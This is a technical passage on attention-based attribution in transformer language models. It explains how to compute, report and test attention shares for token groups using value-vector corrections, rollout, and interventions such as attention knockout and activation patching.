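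The sum describes the whole group, and the mean describes a typical token in it. If someone added 100 tokens of irrelevant text to the document and the model gave them almost no attention, the document's sum would stay at about 0.30, but its mean would halve. The sum has the opposite weakness, since a long document can receive a large share even when no part of it stands out. Reporting both the sum and the number of tokens is therefore best.

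*Deneb-Vritra* (2026) compares attention shares with token counts in a model whose input includes a "state" and a question. The question made up 14.9% of the key tokens but received 27.4% of the attention in the middle layers, about 1.8 times its share of the key tokens. The state received a larger share of the attention in layer 27, 32.6%, but it made up 38.5% of the tokens, so it received less than it would have with equal weights.

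Many image tokens with low weights can add up to a considerable share of attention. Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Redundant Tokens Are Alike*, studied what they call dead tokens in LLaVA-v1.5-7B, a model that reads images and text. The model represents these image tokens in nearly the same way in every picture, and they don't resemble any particular word. Pairs that included a dead token had low attention on average, but dead tokens are so numerous that as a group they accounted for about as much attention as the "alive" tokens, which carry most of the image-specific content. Kim and colleagues warn that the group's total doesn't show that dead tokens contain useful visual information.

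Their totals also differ from ordinary shares. For every pair of tokens, they take the attention weight in each direction and keep the larger. In a model whose tokens can't attend to later ones, one of the two weights is always zero, so their measure combines the attention a group gives with the attention it receives.

Averages per token are most useful for comparing parts of the same text. Bollepally and colleagues found that emotion-related tokens received 1.89 times as much attention per token as the rest of the user's message. They counted a token as emotion-related if its vector in layer 11 pointed at least slightly in the direction typical of the emotion. This rule may have favoured tokens near the end of the message, because their vectors can take in emotional content from more earlier words. Those tokens are also closer to the reply, so their position could explain some of the difference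 in attention.

Dividing each group's share by its length can mislead when one group keeps growing. *Balancing Efficiency and Efficacy* (Kang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the mean attention per image token by the mean per text token, and treats a high ratio as a sign that the model is extracting visual information. Suppose an image has 300 tokens and a share of 0.3, while the text has 70 tokens and a share of 0.7. The means are 0.001 and 0.01, so the ratio is 0.1. The model then writes another 630 tokens, bringing the text to 700, and the image's share drops to 0.1. The means are now about 0.00033 and 0.0013, so the ratio has risen to 0.26 even though the image's share has fallen by two thirds.

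Kang and colleagues use the ratio to switch the model between writing out its reasoning and continuing it in vectors that don't correspond to single words. They compare each value with the one at the start of the current phase. This limits the problem, but each written phase lasts at least 512 tokens, so the longer text, rather than renewed attention to the image, may still cause some switches. The same caution applies to the lookback ratio, which compares average attention to the prompt with average attention to the generated text.

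### Combining heads, layers and query positions

Most published shares use the mean over heads, which can hide a specialised head. If one of 40 heads gives a token a weight of 0.8 and the others give it nothing, the mean is 0.02. The maximum keeps the 0.8, but it discards the other heads' weights and tends to be higher in models with more heads.

The order of the steps also matters when the analyst takes the maximum across heads. Suppose one head gives a document's two tokens weights of 0.6 and 0, and another gives them 0 and 0.6. Taking the highest weight for each token and then adding gives the document 1.2, while adding within each head and then taking the highest total gives it 0.6. With the mean, either order gives 0.6.

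An average over all layers can also hide large differences. *On the Limits of Token Reduction for Efficient Unified Vision Language Training* reports that the image's share drops sharply in the deeper layers when a model answers questions about an image, but stays high throughout when the model generates one. Bollepally and colleagues found that the user's whole message received 5.8% of the attention on average, while its emotion-related tokens alone received 7.5% in layer 13. Some analysts use only some of the layers. *Segmentation-Based Attention Entropy* uses the middle 40%, a rule that can be applied to a model of any depth.

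Averaging over clusters of layers gives a different result from averaging over layers. If a group has a share of 0.4 in layer 0 of Qwen3-14B and 0.1 in each of the other 39 layers, its average over layers is about 0.11. Its average over the four clusters that Sorokoletova and colleagues found is 0.175, because layer 0 is a cluster by itself and so counts for a quarter of the average.

Some models also have local layers, in which each position can read only nearby tokens. In *Deneb-Vritra*, local and global layers gave similar results, but the input had only 101 tokens, so the local layers, which could read across 128, could read all of it. In a prompt of several thousand tokens, a document at the beginning would have a share of zero in every local layer, whatever it contained. Shares should therefore be computed separately for the two types of layer.

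The choice of query positions depends on which part of the output the claim concerns. *G-IdiomAlign* uses only the positions in the part of the output that contains the answer. *Precedent-Informed Reasoning* (2026), which aims to shorten a model's reasoning, uses a single position. It inserts a short request for a summary, followed by the token that closes the reasoning, and measures the attention from that token to each earlier step. This gives a single figure per step, but the figure describes how the model attends when asked for a summary, which may differ from how it attends when it continues reasoning.

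Analysts can easily choose positions that are off by one. A language model predicts each token at the position before it, so the attention used to predict the first token of an answer is at the last token of the prompt. Averaging over the answer's own tokens therefore leaves out the first prediction, which is the only one that matters for a one-word answer such as "yes" or "no".

Pooling several answers raises a similar issue, because averaging over tokens gives longer answers more weight, while averaging over answers weights them equally. If the document has a share of 0.5 in a 10-token answer and 0.2 in a 190-token answer, the average over tokens is 0.215 and the average over answers is 0.35.

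### Recording the weights

Most software for running language models doesn't store attention weights. A plain implementation builds a table for each head, with a row for every query position and a column for every key token. For a prompt of 10,000 tokens, each table has 100 million entries. Qwen3-14B has 40 layers of 40 heads, so its tables would hold 160 billion entries, or about 320 gigabytes at two bytes each.

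FlashAttention, a widely used fast implementation, never writes out these tables. It works through the key tokens in blocks, inside the processor's small but fast on-chip memory, and keeps only running totals. Take the earlier example of four tokens whose scores had exponentials of 5, 2, 2 and 1, and suppose each block contains two tokens. After the first block, the software has a total of 7, along with the sum of the first two value vectors, each multiplied by its exponential. The second block raises the total to 10 and adds the other two value vectors in the same way. Dividing the summed vectors by 10 gives the same mixture as the weights 0.5, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.1, but the software has not saved those weights anywhere. (The real procedure also rescales the totals as it goes, to keep the exponentials from becoming too large.)

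An analyst can get the attention weights by switching to a plain implementation that returns them, or by attaching a hook, a small function that copies values while the model runs. *G-IdiomAlign* used hooks to collect Qwen3-8B's attention weights after the softmax. For long prompts, it is more efficient to save the query and key vectors and recompute only the rows for the chosen query positions. A 50-token answer then needs 50 rows per head, even if the prompt has 10,000 tokens.

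Changing the implementation can introduce small rounding differences, which occasionally lead the model to choose a different word and continue differently. Analysts can avoid this by generating the answer as usual, saving it, and then running the prompt and saved answer through the model again to record the weights.

Storage can still be a problem. Sorokoletova and colleagues limited each answer to 50 tokens to avoid running out of memory, and their attention data still took up about 600 gigabytes. Summing the weights by group during the run saves most of this space. With four groups, Qwen3-14B then requires storing only 6,400 numbers per generated token, regardless of the prompt's length.

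### What a report must state

Another researcher should be able to reproduce the figure from the description alone. For the document's share of 0.30 in the worked example, a sufficient description might be:

The share is the sum of the post-softmax attention weights on the document's 100 tokens. We measured it at one position, the fifth token of the answer, where the model predicts the sixth, and averaged it with equal weight over all 36 layers and all 32 query heads. The start token is a separate group. Template markers belong to the message they open, and a token that crosses a boundary belongs to the group that contains most of its characters.

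In many recent models, several query heads share the same keys and values, as Leng and colleagues point out. Each still has its own attention weights, so an average should include every query head.

The report should also include the exact model version, the full prompt with its template, and the text generation settings, including the random seed if the model sampled its words. If the figure covers many prompts, the report should state how many and whether each answer or each token counted equally. If heads were selected by role, it should list them and give the score, cut-off and text used to select them. If a language model labelled the tokens, other researchers need its instructions and preferably the labels.

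Publishing the sums for each head, layer and query position, and the number of tokens in each group, makes the figure much easier to check. Readers can then compute the mean per token, leave out the start token, or select other layers without running the model again. They would need individual token weights only to take each token's maximum over heads or to regroup the tokens.

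## Why a large share can have a small effect

Even a correctly computed and fully described share may be a poor guide to what would change if the model couldn't read the group. Part of the reason is within each attention head, where a short formula gives the exact effect of blocking a group. The rest is in what happened before the head ran and what later layers do with its output.

### Blocking a group in one head

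Take one head at one query position. Let a be the share of group G, and let v(j) be the value vector of token j. The weighted mean of the group's value vectors is

m_G = (1/a) × Σ a(i, j) · v(j), summing over all j in G.

Let m_R be the same kind of mean for the remaining tokens, whose weights add up to 1 − a. The head's output mixes the two means:

output = a · m_G + (1 − a) · m_R.

Now suppose we block the head from reading G. The softmax divides each remaining weight by 1 − a, so that they add up to 1 again. Their proportions stay the same, and the output becomes m_R. Subtracting this from the original output gives what the head has lost:

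change = a · m_G + (1 − a) · m_R − m_R = a(m_G − m_R).

The effect therefore depends on both the group's share and the difference between what the head reads from the group and what it would read instead.

Suppose each value vector is a single number. If a group has a share of 0.60 and a mean of 1.1, and the other tokens have a mean of 1.0, blocking the group lowers the output from 1.06 to 1.00, a change of 0.06. If a second group has a share of only 0.05 but a mean of 21, and the other tokens have a mean of 1.0, blocking it lowers the output from 2.00 to 1.00. The second group has a twelfth of the first group's share but almost 17 times its effect. Small effects are likely when two groups contain the same information, such as two documents that both give the date of a meeting.

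Value vectors can also cancel within a group. Suppose a group contains two tokens with weights of 0.3 each and values of 5 and −3, while the other tokens have a mean value of 1. The group's mean is also 1, so blocking the whole group changes nothing, even though its share is 0.60. Blocking only the first token lowers the output from 1 to about −0.71, and blocking only the second raises it to about 2.71.

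Engineers can use this formula to save memory. A language model stores the key and value vectors of earlier tokens in a cache, and for long texts the cache can take up more memory than the model. Many methods shrink it by deleting the tokens that received the least attention. *CAOTE* (2025) instead calculates how much the head's output would change without each token, and gives an example where this calculation changes which token to delete. *Monte Carlo Estimation for KV Cache Eviction* (2026) also concludes from the formula that a token matters only if it receives some attention and its value vector differs from the head's current output.

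*DropKV* (Zhang, Gurses and colleagues, 2026) proves a formula for any set of tokens that is equivalent to a(m_G − m_R), but with the sign reversed because it subtracts the old output from the new one. The paper's method scores each token separately, which works well only if the separate effects don't largely cancel. The paper tested this on tokens that were candidates for deletion, in three models with inputs of 128,000 tokens. In 77–91% of cases, depending on the model, the effects leaned towards a common direction and so couldn't cancel completely. But the lean was slight, and at the median it guaranteed only that 7–11% of their combined size would remain, so a good deal of cancellation is possible in real models.

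### Attention sinks

A sink can have a very large share while its value vector adds almost nothing to the output. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi et al., 2020) found this in BERT, where the separator token, which marks the end of a passage, received high attention weights but had short value vectors. The more weight a head gave the separator, the shorter the vector tended to be (a rank correlation of −0.69). For ordinary words, the correlation was close to zero (−0.06).

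Blocking a sink can have a large effect even if its value vector is close to zero. Suppose a sink has a share of 0.90 and a value of 0, while the other tokens have a mean value of 1. The output is 0.10. If we block the sink, the remaining weights grow tenfold and the output rises to 1.00. The formula gives 0.90 × (0 − 1) = −0.90, where the minus sign means that blocking raises the output. The sink scales down the head's output, and its share measures how strongly it does so at this position. If a document contains the sink, the document's share and the effect of blocking the document can both be large for reasons unrelated to its text.

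In the same head, another group could have a share of 0.08 and supply most of the output. So a low share in a head with a strong sink is weak evidence that the group doesn't matter.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone (2026) propose in *Contribution Weights* that sinks both reduce a head's output and cancel a drift in it. The drift arises when a head spreads many small weights over irrelevant tokens whose value vectors point partly in the same direction. In Llama-3.1-8B, the value vectors of later tokens had a cosine similarity of about 0.2 with each other. (Cosine similarity is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.) The first token's value vector pointed slightly away from theirs, with an average similarity of about −0.2.

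They tested this by shrinking the first token's value vector in layers 2–30 while leaving the attention weights unchanged. The model got steadily worse at predicting text, so the vector matters despite its small size. This doesn't establish that the vector works by cancellation, because the model would probably also get worse if the sink supplied a constant offset that later layers had adapted to during training. They also found that a head's output is smallest when the sink's share is somewhat below 1, and they attribute this to the opposed directions. But their formula gives the same pattern when the vectors are at right angles, so the measured similarities are better evidence for their account than this pattern is.

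A sink's share may still help to predict errors such as hallucinations.

### Content from other tokens

The formula is exact for a head, but it describes the value vectors at those positions rather than the words. Earlier layers may already have moved a document's content into the vectors of the instruction that follows it.

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, measured how quickly this becomes a problem. They trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. In "the key to the cabinets", the answer depends on "key". The model made its prediction from a special token that could attend to every word. Abnar and Zuidema replaced each word in turn with a marker for an unknown word, recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed, and compared these changes with the special token's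 attention weights.

The average rank correlation was 0.69 in the first layer and 0.10 in the second. It was slightly negative in the third and fourth layers, then rose to 0.29 in the sixth. The results varied widely between sentences, and the model was tiny by current standards. But the drop after one layer of mixing fits Jain and Wallace's results for classifiers with and without mixing.

### Indirect routes to the output

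Mixing also lets the model use a group without reading from it at the position where it produces the answer. In *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost*, Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues (2026) traced one such case in three models that read images and text (Qwen2.5-VL-32B, InternVL3-8B and Gemma-3-12B). The models had to answer "Yes" if a request was safe in the pictured situation and "No" if it wasn't.

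The inputs came in pairs with opposite correct answers. In 57 pairs, the image was the same and one word of the request differed, as in "Can I stand behind the railing?" and "Can I stand beyond the railing?" with a picture of a cliff edge. In another 60 pairs, the request was the same and only a small region of the image differed, such as the colour of a traffic light. For each pair that a model answered correctly, the researchers measured how much its preference for "Yes" over "No" differed between the two inputs. They then blocked certain positions from attending to others and measured how much of that difference remained.

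The models produce their answer at the final token of the input. When Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues blocked that token from attending to the changed word, at least 92% of the gap remained, even when they did so in every layer. For the image pairs, they blocked the final token from attending to any of the visual tokens, and again at least 92% remained.

The models still depended on the changed word or image, but the evidence reached the final token in two steps. Text later in the input first read the evidence, and then the final token read that text. Blocking these connections within groups of neighbouring layers had much larger effects:

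| Connection blocked | Gap remaining, word pairs | Gap remaining, image pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Final token reading the evidence | at least 92% | at least 92% |
| Later text reading the evidence | 55–70% | 24–56% |
| Final token reading the later text | 18–51% | 32–73% |

The ranges cover the three models and, in the last two rows, the layers where blocking mattered. A separate test gave similar results. It copied the model's internal vectors from the safe input into its run on the unsafe one, at one layer and at chosen positions, to see where this restored the safe verdict. In early layers, copying the vectors at the changed word restored it almost completely. In middle layers, copying those in the text after the evidence had the strongest effect, and from 54–70% of the way through the model, copying those at the final token alone was enough.

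A share measured at the final token wouldn't have shown this route. The "later text" included the rest of the request and the chat template's markers, so an analyst would have counted attention to it as attention to the instruction or the template. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues didn't report how much attention the final token gave the image, so their result isn't a measured case of a large share having a small effect. But it does mean that the verdict could have been the same whether that share was high or low.

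Attention was more informative at the positions that did read the image. In 59 image pairs, a model identified the hazard when asked about it directly but still judged both pictures safe. The text after the image attended less to the changed region in these pairs than in correctly judged pairs, in the layers where this text normally reads the image. Strengthening that attention corrected 19 of the 59 pairs, while strengthening attention to random visual tokens corrected 10. Strengthening attention to visual tokens chosen by how far each would push the text's vectors towards "unsafe" corrected 32. This selection method takes the content of the value vectors into account.

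Not every task uses this route. Dehghan Tarzjani and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on object recognition, in which the last position retrieved information directly from the visual tokens. They studied only yes/no verdicts. In longer answers, information can also travel indirectly through the model's own text, because a sentence that summarises a document can pass the document's content on to later sentences.

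Gated DeltaNet layers have a memory that works without attention weights, so it can carry a document's content to later positions even if we block every attention head from reading the document. *In-Model Context Compression with Agentic Soft Tokens for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (He, Fan and colleagues, 2026) uses this memory to shorten an agent's context. The method merges tokens whose content the memory can largely reproduce but keeps exact values such as identifiers, and the agents perform about as well as before. This suggests that the memory holds a considerable part of what the agents have read.

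### What later layers do with the output

A head's output passes through all the later layers before it affects the answer. Suppose a head adds 0.5 to the score of the word "yes", and a later layer responds by subtracting 0.4. Blocking the head then lowers the final score by only 0.1. If the later layer subtracts 0.8 instead, blocking the head raises the final score, even though the head's own contribution was positive. Later layers may also not use the head's output.

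Tarasov, Lashukov and colleagues (2026) report a clear mismatch between a layer's attention and its effect in *Progressive Cramming*. They optimised a single artificial input vector until a language model could reproduce a whole passage from it, then placed the vector in front of the original passage. The vector received 20–60% of the attention in some layers. With the vector in place, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy at choosing the right continuation of a text fell from about 62% to 41%.

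The vector received the most attention in late layers, but blocking it in any one of them made little difference to accuracy. Blocking it in the first several layers restored normal accuracy. When Tarasov and colleagues instead blocked it in more and more layers, starting from the last, accuracy stayed low until they reached the early layers. It is therefore unlikely that blocking one late layer made little difference only because the other late layers had the same effect. These results are evidence against the obvious explanation that the vector lowered accuracy by taking attention away from the real text.

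The experiment can't separate all the causes. The vector occupied the first position, where attention sinks usually form, so the late heads may have taken little from it. Or they may have written something that didn't affect the choice of continuation. In either case, averaging the vector's share over all layers would have given the most weight to the layers where the vector had the least effect.

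Hwang, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior-Preserving KV Cache Compression*, estimated how deleting tokens would affect the final output without running the model again for each deletion. They used the same formula to calculate the change in each head's output, added these changes across heads and layers, and converted the total into a change in next-token probabilities. On Llama-3.1-8B, this estimate tracked the measured effects of deleting tokens better than attention or the change in head outputs did.

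Hwang and colleagues' compression results follow the same order. Without compression, Qwen3-8B scored 86.1 on a test of finding and combining information in texts of about 8,000 tokens. At the heaviest compression, it scored 47.9 when the tokens to keep were chosen by attention, 56.7 when they were chosen by *CAOTE*'s estimate of the change in head outputs, and 66.2 when they were chosen by estimated effect on the next token. The gains don't come only from a better measure of importance, because Hwang and colleagues also account for interactions between deletions when choosing tokens.

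Even this estimate leaves out how later layers respond, which Hwang and colleagues treat as approximation error. The safety-verdict study suggests that this error can be large. Around the layer where the verdict moved to the final token, a single direction in that token's vector largely determined the answer. That direction was almost at right angles to the one the output layer uses to choose between "Yes" and "No", so later layers had to convert it. An estimate that left out those layers would probably have found that the direction had almost no effect on the answer.

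### Corrections based on value vectors

Researchers have proposed several alternatives to raw attention that need only one ordinary run of the model. Kobayashi and colleagues multiply each attention weight by the length of the vector it applies to. With x(j) for the vector that the head receives at token j, their measure is

‖a(i, j) · f(x(j))‖, where f(x) = (x · W_V + b_V) · W_O.

The double bars stand for length, and b_V is a constant that some models add to the value vector. Adding up these lengths over a group and dividing by the total for all tokens gives a figure comparable to a share.

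This fixes the main problem with sinks, since a short vector now counts for little. In BERT, it also corrected attention weights' overstatement of how much the model took from common words. Common words had shorter vectors than rare ones, with a rank correlation of 0.75 between a word's position in the frequency list and the length of its vector, but attention weights showed almost no such pattern. However, length doesn't measure direction, so two long vectors that cancel each other both count in full.

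Cunningham and Muça Cirone add direction. Their contribution weight for a token is

c(i, j) = a(i, j) × (‖ṽ(j)‖ / ‖o(i)‖) × cos(o(i), ṽ(j)),

where ṽ(j) is the value vector after multiplication by the output matrix, and o(i) is the attention output at the query position. They use either one head's output or the combined output of all heads in the layer. A token counts more if its vector is long and points the same way as the output, and its contribution is negative if it points the opposite way. The contributions add up to 1, so an analyst can sum them by group as with attention weights.

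The four examples from earlier in this section show what these corrections do:

| Example | Share | Share based on lengths | Contribution weight | Output before and after blocking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar content | 0.60 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.06 → 1.00 |
| Distinctive content | 0.05 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 2.00 → 1.00 |
| Opposed values | 0.60 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| Sink | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 → 1.00 |

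Both corrections identify the group with a low share and a large value, but they don't show whether a group is replaceable. In the first example, the group supplies 62% of the output, but blocking it changes the output by only about 6% because the head reads nearly the same thing from the other tokens. The corrections also correctly show that the sink supplies no content, but not that blocking it would multiply the output by ten. An analyst who wants the effect of blocking in a single head should therefore calculate a(m_G − m_R) directly from the same recorded vectors.

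Cunningham and Muça Cirone tested their measure on four language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They ranked tokens in each head by raw attention, by attention multiplied by vector length (with and without dividing by the length of the output), and by the size of the contribution weight. They then set the value vectors of the highest- or lowest-ranked tokens to zero and measured how much worse the model predicted the text. If a ranking is good, removing the top tokens should make predictions much worse, and removing the bottom ones should have little effect. On a set of maths problems, contribution weights did best on both tests in every model, and raw attention did worst. The order was largely the same on general web text.

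However, the test favors contribution weights, because setting a value vector to zero without rescaling the other weights removes exactly the part of the output that the measure counts. The test didn't include blocking a token before the softmax, which also changes the other weights. It also ranked individual tokens rather than groups such as documents or instructions.

Cunningham and Muça Cirone excluded sinks from their main tests. When they allowed sinks to be removed, deleting the tokens with the most attention made the models collapse immediately. They see this as a failure of attention, because it ranks tokens without meaningful content as the most important. But their test scores a ranking higher when removing its top tokens does more damage, and the models did need these tokens, though not for their meaning. In Qwen3-8B, which has several sinks, most of the measures ranked some of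 them low, so deleting the lowest-ranked tokens damaged the model early. The results therefore support contribution weights as a measure of which meaningful tokens supply a layer's attention output, but not as a measure of everything the model needs.

The size of the correction depends heavily on the first token. In Llama-3.1-8B, attention weights alone explained only about 8% of the variation in the first token's contribution weights, but 45% for all other tokens. Multiplying attention by directional alignment raised the figure for the other tokens to 83%. For the 1-billion-parameter Llama model, the first token received 63% of the attention on average and had a contribution weight of 0.24. (The paper gives a larger gap for the 3B and 8B models, but its figures for the two are identical, which may be a copying error.)

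### Rollout and flow

Abnar and Zuidema addressed the mixing of content between tokens by combining attention across layers. Their first method, attention rollout, treats each weight as the fraction of content that passes from one position to another. Each position also keeps its own content through the residual stream, so they count half of each layer's result as coming from there:

Â(l) = 0.5 · A(l) + 0.5 · I, and rollout = Â(L) · … · Â(2) · Â(1).

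A(l) is the table of attention weights in layer l, averaged over heads. I is the identity matrix, which leaves every position unchanged. Multiplying the tables adds up all the routes from an input token to a later position.

Suppose an input has a document token, an instruction token and a final token. In layer 1, the instruction token gives the document a weight of 0.8 and itself 0.2, while the final token attends only to itself. In layer 2, the final token gives the document 0.1, the instruction 0.8 and itself 0.1. To account for the residual stream, rollout halves these weights and adds 0.5 to the final token's own weight, which gives 0.05, 0.4 and 0.55. The same step in layer 1 makes the vector at the instruction token 40% document and 60% instruction. The document's rollout value is therefore 0.05 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.21, and the instruction's is 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.24. These values are nearly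 equal, although the instruction's layer 2 weight is eight times the document's.

Their second method, attention flow, treats the weights as capacities, like the widths of pipes, and calculates the most that could flow from each input token to the output. In the verb experiment, both methods reached a correlation of about 0.70 with the measured effects by the last layer, compared with 0.29 for raw attention. On a larger pretrained model that classified film reviews, all three methods' correlations with gradients were below 0.15 and differed little.

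Rollout can correct a share when content has moved through other tokens, and it would count some of the indirect route in the safety-verdict models. But it leaves out the value and output matrices, normalisation and the feed-forward networks, as Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026) point out in *Interior interpretability with attention rollout*. A sink with an empty value vector therefore counts in full in every layer. The fixed half that rollout assigns to the residual stream is also a guess. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues measured both the residual and attention parts in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, and found that attention mixes tokens less than researchers had assumed.

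Biccari and colleagues studied transformers that predict a person's age from blood measurements. As they multiplied more layers together, the rollout values came to depend only weakly on which position they were calculated for. In a language model, the first token can read only from itself, so its rollout value for itself is always 1. If all positions approach the same values, they must therefore approach assigning everything to the first token. Abnar and Zuidema, whose own models could read ahead, warned that both methods would be biased towards early tokens in models that can't, and recommended correcting for it.

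*AtMan* (2023) tested rollout on generative models. On one that reads images, rollout produced misleading peaks at the last two image patches. On questions about a text, it located the relevant words much less precisely than *AtMan*'s own method, which changes attention and measures the effect on the output. Locating the expected words tests plausibility rather than faithfulness. The paper left out flow because it takes too long to compute. Its running time grows with the fourth power of the number of tokens, so doubling the length of a text makes the calculation 16 times as long.

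## Testing shares by intervention

To test whether a group's share shows how much an answer depended on that group, an analyst has to intervene on the model and measure what changes. The analyst first fixes a measure of the output, then chooses an intervention, adds controls, compares the measured effects with those predicted from the shares, and repeats the comparison on prompts not used in the earlier choices.

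### Measuring the output

The usual measure is the probability the model gives to its original answer. The analyst saves that answer, changes the input or the model, and has the model score the saved text instead of writing a new answer. The probability of a long answer is a product of many token probabilities, so researchers usually take its logarithm and often average it over the answer's tokens.

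Which group looks more important can depend on whether changes are measured in probability or log probability. A fall in probability from 0.9 to 0.6 is a change of 0.3, or 0.41 in natural log probability. A fall from 0.010 to 0.001 is a change of 0.009, but 2.3 in natural log probability. The analyst should therefore choose the scale before seeing any results.

A saved answer can also become less likely because a different wording of the same content has become more likely. For questions with short answers, it is safer to measure the gap between two candidate answers, such as "Yes" and "No", or to count how often the answer itself changes.

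### What each intervention tests

| Intervention | What the analyst changes | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the text | Removes the group's tokens from the input | What would the model do with a prompt that never contained the group? |
| Masking at all layers | Stops every later position from reading the group | Does the answer need the group if the prompt's layout stays the same? |
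| Attention knockout in a window | Stops chosen positions from reading chosen tokens in a few layers | Where does the information travel? |
| Masking and renormalising | Sets a group's recorded weights to zero and rescales the rest | What does a head's output lose? |
| Adding an attention bias | Raises or lowers the group's scores before the softmax | What happens if the model attends to the group more or less? |
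| Ablating heads | Sets the output of chosen heads to zero | Does the answer need these heads? |
| Patching activations | Copies internal vectors from another run | Do these vectors carry what differs between the two runs? |

Deleting a group moves all later text to earlier positions and can leave an instruction that refers to a missing document. Masking avoids position shifts and gaps in the sequence, but the instruction still refers to something the model can't access. If no later position can attend to the group in any layer, the group's content can't travel through other tokens either. Gated DeltaNet layers would need a separate way to block the group. The start token should stay unmasked because it is often an attention sink.

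In *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*, Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023) introduced attention knockout to find out where information moves. They gave GPT-2 and GPT-J sentences such as "Beats Music is owned by", which the models should complete with "Apple". To stop the last position from attending to the subject's tokens, they set those attention scores to minus infinity before the softmax, which makes the weights exactly zero. They did this in every head for several consecutive layers at a time, nine of 48 in GPT-2 and five of 28 in GPT-J.

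Blocking the last position's attention to the subject in the middle and upper layers lowered the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking its attention to the other words lowered the probability by 35–45%, with the largest effect in earlier layers. These results show at which layers the last position depends on each part of the sentence, but not where the model stores the fact.

*A Mechanistic Analysis of a Transformer* (2024) blocks several layers at once because the last position can often collect the same information one layer earlier or later. A narrow window of blocked layers can therefore miss a real dependence, but widening the window makes it harder to tell where the information passes.

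To specify a knockout fully, the analyst must list the query positions, the key tokens and the layers. *Deneb-Vritra* does this for each connection it tests, such as attention from the marker in front of an answer option to the question. It also blocks other kinds of connections in the same layers, to check that the effect doesn't come from disturbing those layers in general. *Back to the Question* (2026), which studies how irrelevant images cause errors, reports the share of those errors that each knockout corrects, with 95% intervals calculated by resampling the test items 10,000 times.

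An analyst can mask a group and renormalise the remaining weights using recorded vectors, without running the model again. Rescaling makes a large difference to the result. In the earlier example, the group has a share of 0.60 and nearly the same content as the other tokens. Setting its weights to zero without rescaling lowers the output from 1.06 to 0.40, and this drop measures what the group supplied. With rescaling, the output falls only to 1.00, which measures what the head loses when it attends only to the other tokens. *Retrieval Capacity of Self-Attention Under Competition* (2026) shows that rescaling can shrink or enlarge the error in a head's output after tokens are removed, and that effects on the full model can differ because later layers change too.

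Adding a bias b to all of a group's scores multiplies their exponentials by e^b. A share of a then becomes

a · e^b / (a · e^b + 1 − a).

A bias of 0.69 doubles the exponentials, so a share of 0.30 rises to 0.46. A very large negative bias has the same effect as a knockout. Trying several values shows whether the output changes steadily with the share. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes methods that move attention from sinks or generated text to image tokens, partly to reduce hallucinations. When such a change helps, it shows that the model could have used more attention to the image, but not that its original answer depended on the image in proportion to the original share.

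Head ablation removes everything a head reads, so it tests the head rather than a token group. It can check whether the heads included in a share matter for the task. Quirke (2026), in *Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable*, found five heads in Qwen2.5-7B whose removal cut the probability of correct answers to clock-time problems by a factor of about 6.5. The largest effect on any other type of task was a factor of about 1.6. Restoring the leading head's normal output at the prompt's tokens repaired 82% of the damage, while restoring it at the answer's tokens repaired 6%.

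To test whether this head carries the operation the model should perform, Quirke patched its activation from an addition problem into a subtraction problem. The log-probability of the addition problem's answer rose by 1.21. In a control where both problems required the same operation, the corresponding rise was 1.34. The patch had moved general context from one prompt to the other. Without the control, the first result would have looked like evidence that the head had a specific role. Quirke ran the full set of controls for only about half of the combinations of model and task, so other heads may still carry an operation in this way.

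### Direct and total effects

The total effect of a group is the change in the output when the group is removed and everything computed from it changes too. The direct effect is the change when the answer's positions can't attend to the group but the vectors at all other positions stay the same. In the safety-verdict models from the previous section, the image had a small direct effect on the final token but a large total effect.

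*CASE* (2026) uses a mask that removes only the instruction's direct effect on the answer. The mask stops every answer position from attending to the instruction, in all layers and heads. The paper proves that the answer then does not directly depend on the instruction once the vectors at the written reasoning are fixed. The instruction can still affect the answer through that reasoning, which the model wrote while it could attend to the instruction.

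A direct effect can also exist when the total effect is zero. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) gives an example in which the outcome is the average of a retrieved value, which is 0 or 1, and the value from a later step. The later step usually copies the retrieved value, but in about one run in ten it does the opposite. In those runs, changing the retrieved value moves the later value in the opposite direction, so the outcome stays at 0.5. If the later step is held fixed, the retrieval has a direct effect of 0.25.

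Approximating a total effect with a direct one can save a lot of computation, but it may be much less accurate. In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) studied which steps in a model's written reasoning influence later ones. Their main method, AttriCoT, deletes one step at a time, runs the model on the remaining text and measures how the log-probability of each later step changes. It then fits a score for every pair of steps.

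Wei and colleagues also tried a version that takes less compute because it needs only one full run. It sets a step's attention weights to zero in a single layer, rescales the others, and passes the new head outputs through that layer's feed-forward network and straight to the output layer. They point out that this is an approximation, because deleting a step would also change the key and value vectors of later steps. They neglect these "second-order effects", which include every indirect route through later text.

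The methods were compared by removing the highest-ranked steps, up to 20% of all steps, and measuring how far the log-probability of the target step fell. On school maths problems, AttriCoT scored between 139 and 231 across four models. The best attention-based version scored between 58 and 111, or 35–51% of AttriCoT's score for the same model. The whole gap can't be attributed to the neglected vectors, because the attention-based version also changed only one layer and skipped all later ones. The comparison also favours AttriCoT, which ranks steps using the same kind of deletion as the test. Even so, the result doesn't support treating indirect effects as small.

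Scoring saved text misses the influence a document has on the answer through the model's reasoning. Suppose a model copies a date from a document into its reasoning and then answers. If the analyst deletes the document but keeps the saved reasoning, the date is still there and the answer may hardly change. To measure this influence, the analyst has to let the model write new reasoning without the document, preferably several times. Wei and colleagues keep the text fixed because they want to explain one particular chain of reasoning, and because generating new reasoning takes much more computation.

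An attention share measured at the answer's positions is most comparable to a direct effect, but the claim that an answer depended on a document usually concerns the total effect. If the share predicts the direct effect but not the total effect, the analyst has learned something about how the document's influence reached the answer, but should not report the share as a measure of overall dependence.

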